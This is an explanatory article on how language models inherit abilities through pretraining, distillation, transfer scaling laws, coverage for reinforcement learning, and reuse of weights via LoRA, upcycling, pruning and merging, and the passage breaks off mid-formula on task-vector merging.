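# How AI systems inherit learned behaviour through pretraining, distillation and reuse of weights and data

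## What it means for one AI system to inherit from another

An AI system can learn an ability by trial and error. It makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It can also inherit the ability from a source that already contains it, such as a body of text, another AI system's answers, or that system's internal numbers. Researchers study inheritance under several names, mainly transfer learning and knowledge distillation. Most language models get their abilities from a mixture of inheritance and trial and error, and the cost of building a new model depends a good deal on the mixture.

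Competition mathematics is a good example of the difference, because a program can check the answers and laboratories have tried both approaches on the same model. The usual test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems a year across two papers, and every answer is a whole number. Suppose a laboratory has a fairly small language model that solves few of these problems and wants it to solve most of them.

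### What training changes

A language model is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model in the example has 32 billion weights, which is fairly small for a language model. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A careful solution to an AIME problem can take thousands of these steps. The model's policy is the rule that leads from the text so far to the next token. The term comes from work on games and robots, where a policy is used to choose a move or an action. Teaching the model mathematics means changing its weights so that the sequence of chosen tokens ends at the right answer more often.

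Pretraining is the first and largest round of such changes. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained the models it released in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had no special training in answering questions. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on a smaller and more specific set of data, such as a few thousand worked solutions, with each token of each solution again used as a target.

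Reinforcement learning (RL) is the trial-and-error method, and it needs no worked solutions at all. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it to a base model with 671 billion weights. The model wrote 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Each attempt then received a value relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

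$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation. Ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts in total, and the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

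Under this formula, a problem teaches the model nothing if all 16 attempts fail, because they all earn the same reward and every difference from the mean is zero. Even a successful attempt teaches little for its length, because it receives a single reward however many tokens it took. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 21 to a simple arithmetic question. RL makes the model less likely to repeat that attempt, but doesn't indicate whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic.

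Distillation is a form of inheritance: one model, the student, learns to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher, that can already do the task. In the plainest version the teacher writes out solutions and the student fine-tunes on them, so that every token carries a lesson. Where the teacher's probabilities are available too, training can compare the two models by their KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$, and is zero only when they agree:

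$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

### The same model, taught both ways

DeepSeek's researchers tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that the Qwen team had published. After more than 10,000 steps of RL it averaged 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A second copy of the same base model had no RL, only fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek's finished reasoning model, R1. That copy averaged 72.6%. On a 30-problem test the gap amounts to seven or eight problems, and the distilled copy also came out ahead on the other mathematics, science and programming tests that DeepSeek used. (Scores like these age quickly. By May 2025 the Qwen team had a distilled model with only 8 billion weights at 76.0%.)

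The direction of this result looks fairly solid, but its size is much less certain. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study of distillation for reasoning, compares DeepSeek's result with a similar one from the French company Mistral. Averaged over several benchmarks, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 71.55 and its RL counterpart 58.45, while the scores for Mistral's 24-billion-weight model were 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with RL. A better RL recipe or a less helpful teacher could explain Mistral's smaller margin, but the averages alone do not settle the question. The number of examples also does not reliably predict the size of the effect. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, did better when trained on just 920 distillation examples than when RL was run on it directly. Those examples were all the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023,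 each with a solution by R1.

A comparison between two students leaves out the computation needed to train the teacher. R1 got much of its ability through RL on a model far larger than the students, and distillation spreads an ability that an earlier system has already acquired. DeepSeek's own researchers call distillation economical and effective, but expect that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more RL. A laboratory that already has a strong teacher can still save computation. The Qwen team says that distilling its small models took about a tenth of the GPU hours (hours of work by one AI processor) that the full post-pretraining sequence would have taken.

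Learning by trial and error, as in RL, also depends on inheritance. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight model made no meaningful progress on AIME problems under RL, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size alone doesn't explain this, because another 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2-Math-7B, did improve with RL. It reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the version its makers had tuned in the ordinary way. As its name indicates, Qwen2-Math-7B came from a line built for mathematics. RL may need a model whose attempts occasionally succeed, and pretraining has to supply those first successes.

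Researchers dispute how much RL adds beyond what the model could already do. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that RL tends to raise accuracy on a single attempt but often fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts, while distillation can do both. However, the study also found that RL led its small models to produce good answers that were absent from their original output, which suggests that RL can do more than sharpen what a model has inherited.

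### Data, outputs and weights

Behaviour can pass from one system to another through data, through outputs or through weights, and each calls for a different kind of access.

Inheriting through data has the fewest requirements. A developer needs the text and the computing power to train on it, but no earlier AI system has to exist. The model can learn whatever regularities the text contains, including those in centuries of mathematics. The choice and amount of text seem to matter a great deal. In the Qwen team's own measurements of two base models with 8 billion weights each, Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 20.5 on MATH, a standard set of competition-style problems, and Qwen3-8B scored 60.8. The models also differ in other ways, so the text can't account for the whole gap.

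Inheritance through data also makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model may have learned a test's answers as well as the ability the test is meant to measure. DeepSeek acknowledged that variants of its test problems might be in its pretraining text, so it tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, slightly below its 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, so memorised answers explain at most a small part of its ability.

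Training a student on a teacher's outputs requires access to a working teacher, and the level of access affects what the student can learn. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey article published on the company's model-sharing platform, distinguishes the white-box case, in which the developer can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, from the black-box case, in which only the written text is available. In the white-box case, the student also learns which other tokens the teacher nearly chose.

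Convenience can determine what a student model is trained on as much as secrecy can. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), a case study on problems from the John O'Bryan Mathematics Competition, also used R1 as its teacher. DeepSeek had released R1's weights publicly, so in principle anyone could compute the probabilities. But the study accessed R1 through an API, a paid connection to a model running on someone else's machines. The API did not supply the full probabilities, so the study used R1's step-by-step solutions instead.

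Copying a model's weights passes on more than any other method. The copy has every ability of the original without any training, and a developer can then fine-tune it. But weights only work in a network of the same shape. R1's 671 billion weights don't fit in a network with room for 32 billion, and there is no simple rule for choosing which to keep, so DeepSeek had to train the smaller model on outputs from the larger one to pass on R1's mathematical ability.

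A single model usually inherits in several ways. The 32-billion-weight student started from the Qwen team's trained weights, and through them inherited what pretraining had drawn from the team's text. It later improved by training on R1's outputs. R1 has a similar ancestry, since it began as a copy of the DeepSeek-V3 base model. A model's ability to do mathematics, for example, may therefore have no single source.

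### From model compression to distillation

The idea of training one model on another's outputs is older than language models. The most accurate predictors in the mid-2000s were often ensembles, which combined the answers of hundreds or thousands of separate classifiers and needed too much memory and time for a search engine, a handheld organiser or a hearing aid. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) describes running unlabelled examples through an ensemble, recording its answers, and training one small model to give the same answers. Because unlabelled examples were often scarce, the method could also generate artificial ones. Some of the resulting networks had a thousandth as many parameters (weights) as the ensembles they imitated, and were often just as accurate.

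Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name and a clearer rationale. They argued that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to imagine the same knowledge in a network of another shape. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different network can learn. The teacher's probabilities give far more detail about that mapping than its top answer does. For example, a teacher shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very low probability but "carrot" a much lower one, and a student trained on those probabilities can learn this difference too.

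Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples, and it got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. Most of these errors came from a single badly set number that made the network too unlikely to answer "3". After the researchers corrected that number by hand, using the test results to choose the correction, the network recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

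The 2015 paper also describes an early case of inheritance through weights. Google had spent about six months training an image classifier on 100 million labelled pictures. Hinton and colleagues wanted specialist classifiers for groups of easily confused categories, such as types of bridge or models of car, and started each one as a copy of the general classifier. The specialists then needed a few days of training instead of many weeks.

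By 2026, distillation had become a routine part of building leading models, and developers were using it for more than compression. According to Hugging Face, they still use it to shrink a large model into a small one, as Google did for Gemma 3, but also to merge several specialist models into one, as DeepSeek did for V4, and to let a model teach itself with the help of a hint in its prompt, as the software company Cursor did for Composer 2.5. In the newer uses, the teacher is often no larger than the student.

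A teacher's behaviour can clearly pass into a different network, but it is much less clear exactly what passes and with what drawbacks. A student's AIME score gives little indication of whether it has learned the teacher's general skill or a narrower ability to solve contest problems. The score also does not show whether the student has picked up traits that nobody meant to pass on, or how quickly it can adapt to a task that neither its teacher nor its training text prepared it for.

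## What pretraining passes on and how much later training it saves

Pretraining text is largely a record of things people did, such as proving a theorem, fixing a bug or answering a stranger's question. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of this text, but predicting it well often takes the ability that produced it. For example, a model that has picked up common phrasing can guess that a time follows "The train left at 3:40 and the journey took 85 minutes, so it arrived at". To give a high probability to 5:05, and to the correct arrival time for departure times and journey lengths that never appeared together in its training text, the model has to do something close to addition. Pretraining strengthens whatever in the weights improves such predictions, so a model can learn arithmetic even if nobody set out to teach it.

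Robotics researchers use a similar method called imitation learning. They record an expert's decisions and train a policy to predict, in each situation, the action that the expert took. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. For a text of $H$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$ that follows a prompt $x$, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

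$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})$$

Fine-tuning on a teacher model's written solutions maximises the same quantity as pretraining. The main differences are that pretraining text has many more writers and that most of them were people.

The comparison is imperfect because robotics researchers usually choose a competent expert, whereas the web includes writers at every level. A model trained on the web therefore learns to continue a muddled proof in a muddled way. Written records also tend to leave out the work behind a result. A textbook prints the finished solution but not the failed attempts that came before it. This omission may be one reason later training can add so much.

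### How much data pretraining replaces

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring the benefit of pretraining in units of data. For example, a developer might pretrain a model on ordinary text and then fine-tune it on a small amount of Python code. The fine-tuned model's loss on new Python code is the average negative log probability it gives to each actual next token, so lower is better. A model of the same size trained only on Python would need more Python code to reach the same loss. The extra amount it would need is called the effective data transferred.

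The team, based at OpenAI, trained models in three ways. Some saw only Python, some began with ordinary text, and some began with an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The last two groups then had fine-tuning on Python. The researchers varied both the size of the models and the amount of Python by a factor of about 10,000. Where Python was scarce, the effective data transferred followed a power law:

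$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_T$ is the effective data transferred and $D_F$ is the fine-tuning data, both measured in characters. $N$ is roughly the number of weights. After pretraining on text, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about as many characters as a short novel. The formula gives

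$$D_T \approx 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million characters}$$

Pretraining on text was therefore equivalent to training on about 475 times as much Python as the model actually received. The researchers estimated about 1,000 times for this case from their measured curves, so the formula is accurate here only to within a factor of about two.

The multiplier falls quickly as real data accumulates. With 3 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, the same model's multiplier is about 72. Larger models gain more from pretraining. Because $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, making the model ten times larger raises the transferred amount about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. The multiplier also depends on the pretraining data. For the mix of text and other code, $k$ was 210,000 and $\alpha$ was 0.096, which gives a multiplier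 of about 1,800 in the 40-million-weight example.

The models' ability to predict Python could have come from Python already present in the "ordinary" text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-trained models that Hernandez and colleagues studied predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of the text. To test the explanation, the team mixed that much real Python into the text. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, that equivalent amount should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. Most of the original ability therefore seems to have come from text that wasn't Python.

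These figures leave out the computation used for pretraining. That is fair for a developer who downloads an existing base model, but much less so for one who has to train it. The study also covers only one target, Python, and measures only prediction. It left open whether the law would hold for RL.

Pretraining can also hurt a small model that has plenty of data of its own. Once models with 1 million weights had more than about 100 million characters of Python, they did better trained from scratch than pretrained on text. The pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that would normally bring a model of their size close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that the pretrained weights suited text and adapted poorly to code. They didn't investigate whether better training settings would fix it, and they thought large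 models might behave differently.

### What more pretraining cannot remove

The 2021 law has no term for the amount of pretraining, so it can't indicate when more of it stops helping. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied that amount. He took a model with 2.8 billion weights from Pythia, a public series whose makers had saved copies throughout pretraining, and used 15 of those copies. He fine-tuned each on between 10 and 1,100 tokens from five different sources, 750 runs in all, and fitted the loss $L$ with a formula that earlier researchers had proposed for images:

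$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $p$ is the amount of pretraining, measured in training steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. (Barnett also describes $p$ as tokens, but his fitted values only make sense for steps.) The loss $E$ would remain even with unlimited fine-tuning data, because no text is perfectly predictable. The exponents are separate from those in the 2021 law.

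As pretraining grows, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero and leaves $G$, the transfer gap. No amount of further pretraining on the same kind of text reduces $G$. Fine-tuning data does reduce its effect, since $f^{-\beta}$ multiplies the whole bracket. The gap differed by a factor of 15 between the sources:

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap $G$ | Remaining loss $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 1.758 |
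| Genome of a house cat | 0.548 | 2.677 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 1.373 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 1.367 |
| Encyclopedia of an invented world | 2.570 | 0.538 |

Of the two extremes, the invented encyclopedia benefits more from extra fine-tuning data, and the mathematics papers benefit more from extra pretraining. At the end of Pythia's pretraining, the pretraining term for the encyclopedia is down to about 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57. With 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning data, the formula predicts a loss of 1.66, which unlimited further pretraining would lower only to 1.64. Going from 100 to 1,000 fine-tuning tokens lowers the loss from 2.02 to 1.66. For the mathematics papers, unlimited pretraining would lower the loss by about 0.027, and ten times as much fine-tuning data would lower it by only about 0.020. This is plausible, since a large collection of existing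 text contains plenty of mathematical writing but nothing about the wars of an invented kingdom.

However, $G$ is an imperfect measure of how foreign a subject is. The cat genome has a small gap, although DNA looks nothing like prose. Barnett attributes this to the sequence having little learnable structure, which leaves a model with almost nothing to transfer. The high remaining loss also suggests that there is little structure to learn. The fine-tuning sets were tiny, at most a page or two of text, and all the runs used one size of model. Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps, but he did not test this.

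A 2025 law for image classifiers takes another form. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, pretrained small networks, with 2.5 million to 38 million weights, on up to about 1.2 million pictures and fine-tuned them on four smaller collections. They fitted the error rate as a sum:

$$\text{Error} = a\,P^{-\alpha} + b\,M^{-\beta} + c\,F^{-\gamma} + E_\infty$$

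$P$ is the amount of pretraining data, $M$ the size of the model and $F$ the amount of fine-tuning data. $E_\infty$ is the error that would remain if all three were unlimited, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. On ImageNet100, a set of images in 100 categories, the exponent was 0.620 for pretraining data ($\alpha$) and 0.377 for fine-tuning data ($\gamma$). Doubling the pretraining data therefore cuts the term containing $P$ by about 35%, and doubling the fine-tuning data cuts the term containing $F$ by about 23%.

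This law has no separate transfer gap, but like Barnett's, it predicts that even unlimited pretraining leaves an error that only fine-tuning data can remove. In Barnett's formula, pretraining helps less as fine-tuning data accumulates, whereas the terms in the image law are added together, so extra pretraining lowers the error by the same amount however much fine-tuning data there is. That is hard to reconcile with the falling multiplier that Hernandez and colleagues found for Python, and the additive form may hold only over a limited range.

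Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining data has the strongest influence on the final error, but their exponents only partly support this. On another collection, CIFAR100, the two data exponents were nearly equal (0.609 and 0.587), and on CIFAR10 the pretraining exponent was 10.129, which looks like a failure of the fit. ImageNet100 is also a subset of ImageNet, the family of images used in pretraining, so the new task was unusually close to what the networks had already learned.

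### Coverage and the first success

All these laws measure average error or loss. RL depends more narrowly on whether the model ever produces a good answer for training to reinforce. Coverage is the probability that the model produces such an answer before any further training.

If a model succeeds with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, it needs $1/q$ attempts on average to get its first success. If better pretraining raises $q$ from one in a million to one in a hundred, that average falls from a million attempts to a hundred, a factor of 10,000. An ordinary test score might barely change, because the model still fails 99% of the time.

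The effect on RL is just as large. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at each problem, and the model learns nothing from a group in which all 16 fail. About 15% of groups contain a success when $q$ is one in a hundred, but only about one in 62,500 do when $q$ is one in a million. At that initial rate, a run as long as DeepSeek's, with its 5.3 million attempts, would produce about five successes.

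Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, gave the idea a precise form. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution that the training text came from and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. For a number of attempts $N$, they define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where the answer $y$ comes from the training distribution. This is the share of answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so, despite the name, a low value is good. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 in 10 in the training text and 1 in 1,000 under the model. The ratio is 100, which counts against the model if it has 50 attempts but not if it has 1,000.

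Chen and colleagues proved that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to work, where a model draws $N$ answers and the best is kept. The connection is less settled for RL, but they report that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary there too.

They also proved that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even though it doesn't directly optimize for it, provided that the training text itself covers the task. The logarithm in the loss gives part of the intuition. If an answer occurs in the text, the model's loss is 4.6 units when it gives that answer a probability of one in a hundred, and 13.8 when it gives it one in a million. Because the loss is so high when a model nearly rules out something people write, training keeps the probability of rare but good answers from becoming tiny.

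However, average loss can be a poor guide to coverage. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's coverage could get worse even while its KL divergence from the training distribution kept falling. The average can improve through small gains on common answers even as a few rare ones become too unlikely for the model to produce in practice. A developer who picks the copy of a model with the lowest loss may therefore get a worse starting point for RL.

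### How pretraining decides what RL can do later

Several experiments have tested this by changing the pretraining and then running the same RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies along the way. They ran RL directly on these copies, using school and competition mathematics problems.

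RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount by commercial standards, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. RL raised that to about 18% in the runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some RL runs didn't improve the model at all, depending only on the random seed. This is roughly what one would expect if early success depends on a few lucky attempts, although Bansal and colleagues don't establish the cause.

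RL alone did less well on the harder MATH problems. Pretraining a model four times larger on the same text gave better scores before and after RL, but RL added no more than it had for the small model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger. Extra attempts per problem during RL did not change the final result.

The best simple predictor of success was the base model's pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This fits the coverage account, but Bansal and colleagues used small models and unusually mathematical training data, and leave open whether the pattern holds at the scale of leading systems.

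In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could determine precisely how little exposure is enough because they generated all the training text. A program wrote arithmetic problems with a chosen number of operations and set them in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The models had 100 million weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of these problems.

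In one experiment, the pretraining text covered one setting thoroughly, with up to 20 operations per problem. A second setting appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations, and the researchers varied how often. Reinforcement learning (RL) then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, because the model had seen enough of the second setting's vocabulary for RL to build on.

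The 1% threshold comes from a small model in an artificial world, so it shouldn't be treated as universal. A model with a thousand times the capacity, trained on trillions of tokens, may need a far smaller share. More generally, RL needs something from pretraining to build on, but that can be quite simple.

Developers can also prepare a model for RL through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower selection close to the tasks ahead. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14. On the hardest test problems, with 15 to 20 operations, combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8%. A lot of mid-training followed by a little RL gave the most reliable answers on problems with 11 to 14 operations,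 while a larger share of RL worked better on the hardest ones.

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, ran a similar comparison at a more realistic size. They pretrained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text, which included ordinary mathematics and code. Another got a fifth of its tokens from worked questions and answers in mathematics, science and programming. Both models then went through the same fine-tuning and RL. Averaged over eight tests, the first scored 37.92 and the second 56.66. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 12.29 and 45.21.

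The researchers then tested whether the first model could catch up through more fine-tuning. Before RL, doubling its fine-tuning data raised its average from 26.62 to 34.01. The models with worked solutions in their pretraining all scored higher, from 37.33 to 50.95. Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't fully replace early exposure. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the early exposure also involved far more data. It amounted to 200 billion tokens, which the extra fine-tuning data could not have reached even if every sample had filled the 32,000-token limit. The early exposure may have helped because of its timing or because of its larger volume.

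A base model's scores right after pretraining may not show how well it will do after fine-tuning. In one experiment, adding a small, carefully chosen set of long solutions to the pretraining mix made almost no difference at first: the average score was 64.09 without them and 64.07 with them. After identical fine-tuning, the model that had seen the solutions scored 4.25 points higher.

### When the text comes from other models

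Strong AI models had written that carefully chosen set of solutions. Akter and colleagues included it on purpose, and commercial developers do the same on a larger scale. The Qwen team pretrained Qwen3 partly on trillions of tokens written by its earlier models. Pretraining is hard to separate from distillation here, because the new model learns partly by predicting what an older model wrote.

Model outputs can also enter pretraining data unintentionally. People post chatbot answers on forums, in code repositories and on their own websites, and developers collect those pages along with everything else. DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately added synthetic data to the pretraining text for R1's base model, but had found web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model might have learned from those models indirectly, but did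 not quantify the effect.

Even a small share of chatbot answers in a pretraining corpus could matter. In the experiments above, a 0.3% share of Python more than quadrupled the effective Python data, and a 1% share of very simple problems was enough for RL to build on. Neither experiment used answers scraped from the web, so they show only that a small share of a corpus can have a large influence. The influence of chatbot answers presumably depends on what they contain. A thousand routine emails would add little that human text lacks, but long worked solutions are scarcer in human writing, and text of this sort raised later scores in the study by Akter and colleagues.

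Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's pretraining text includes other models' output, because few developers publish that text and model-written passages are seldom labelled. This also complicates comparisons between training methods. When RL on a base model produces careful step-by-step reasoning, the model may have learned the habit by trial and error or from an older model's examples in its pretraining text. One way to distinguish the two would be to adapt the test that Hernandez and colleagues ran for Python, by adding a known amount of another model's answers to the pretraining text and measuring how much this improves the results of RL.

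## Copying, extending and merging weights

Copying a model's weights exactly requires no training, so the work involved depends only on the size of the file. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, has 540 billion weights. In lecture slides on the cost of AI computing, Hoefler (2025) puts their size at about 1.08 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and half that at 8 bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the larger file in about 15 minutes, whereas Google's training run took about two months on thousands of specialised chips.

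An exact copy of a model has the same faults as the original and gives the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. An 8-bit version of a model pretrained at 16 bits is only an approximation, because its weights have been rounded, and it can lose some ability as a result.

The weights file doesn't contain everything a user might think of as the AI system. Suppose a company has used a programming assistant on its software for six months. The assistant's memory files, the long prompt describing the company's coding rules, and the tools for searching the code and running tests are all outside the weights. Someone who copied only the weights would get a model that programs just as well on a self-contained exercise, but it would have no record of the six months and couldn't run a test until somebody connected a tool. The memory files, prompt and tools are ordinary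 files and programs, so anyone with access to them can copy them too.

### Continued training and LoRA

Developers often copy weights so they can change them. Starting a training run from existing weights instead of random ones is called a warm start, and fine-tuning is the most familiar example. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it is flexible but can also damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise.

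Training all of a model's weights also takes a lot of memory. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weight itself, its gradient (the direction and size of the change suggested by the latest data) and several running records. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 512 gigabytes before it has processed any text.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). A network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA uses

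$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, the sizes are:

$$\text{full matrix: } 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

$$\text{LoRA: } (4{,}096 \times 16) + (16 \times 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

LoRA therefore trains one number for every 128 in the full matrix. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model begins training with exactly its old behaviour. After training, the developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged, or keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file called an adapter. With adapters, a company can serve dozens of specialised versions from one copy of the base model. An adapter is useless without that base model because it contains only changes to the model's weights.

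LoRA's low rank limits which changes it can make, but this often doesn't matter. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but did worse once a dataset contained more information than the adapter could store. In RL on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, probably because one reward per attempt provides very little information to store.

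### Carrying weights into a different shape

Copying and LoRA both keep the network's shape. A developer who wants a larger model than the one already trained can still reuse its weights, by building a larger network that initially computes the same thing. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens described how to do this in *Net2Net* (2015). Suppose a hidden unit, one of the network's internal numbers, has the value $h$ and feeds into the next layer with a weight of 6. The developer makes a second copy of the unit and gives each copy a weight of 3. The next layer still receives

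$$3h + 3h = 6h$$

so the output is unchanged, but the network now has an extra unit to train. A little random noise lets the two copies develop differently. To add depth, the developer inserts a layer that at first passes its input through untouched. The larger network then continues from the smaller one's performance instead of from nothing.

Later work on language models suggests that a model can be extended without keeping its function exactly intact. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, trained a shallow model briefly and then repeated its layers to make a deep one. This disturbs the function at first, but their model with 7 billion weights needed 194 billion tokens to reach a loss that took ordinary training 300 billion.

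Sparse upcycling turns a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, into a mixture of experts. Some layers of a mixture of experts contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that chooses one or a few of them for each token. The developer makes, say, eight copies of the trained block in each of these layers, adds an untrained router and continues training. The experts start out identical and diverge because the router sends them different tokens. This increases the model's capacity much more than its computation per token. In the original experiments, published as *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2022), upcycled models outperformed the dense originals after further training that used about half as much computation as the original training.

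Results from 2025 are more mixed. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) randomised part of each copied expert so that the experts would specialise sooner. Their model used 5.9 billion weights per token and roughly matched a 13-billion-weight dense model with about a quarter of the training computation. Part of that saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which takes less computation to train anyway. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) found that the longer the dense model had trained, the less the upcycled one gained from additional data. This resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models pretrained on text. With a large enough budget, training from scratch becomes the better choice.

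Going from a large network to a small one is harder, because some weights must be removed. Pruning removes the parts that seem to matter least. NVIDIA's Minitron method, from *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024), runs about a thousand samples of text through the model and measures how strongly each unit responds. It deletes the weakest units, then repairs the resulting damage by distillation, with the original model as the teacher. NVIDIA used this method to cut a 15-billion-weight model to 8 billion and 4 billion. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch, but the compute needed to train the whole family fell only by a factor of 1.8, because NVIDIA still had to train the 15-billion-weight model.

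NVIDIA's *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) reports producing 9-billion and 6-billion-weight models together from a 12-billion-weight parent, using 110 billion tokens. It claims a saving of more than 360 times, which is roughly correct if each smaller model would otherwise have needed the parent's 20 trillion tokens. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) applies pruning and distillation repeatedly, with each model in the series providing the starting weights for the next smaller one.

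### Adding and averaging weights

If two copies of a base model have learned different tasks, a developer may be able to combine them with ordinary arithmetic. The usual method begins with a task vector, the list of all the changes that fine-tuning made. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, then

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

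and the simplest way to merge $n$ models is to add the average of their task vectors to the base:

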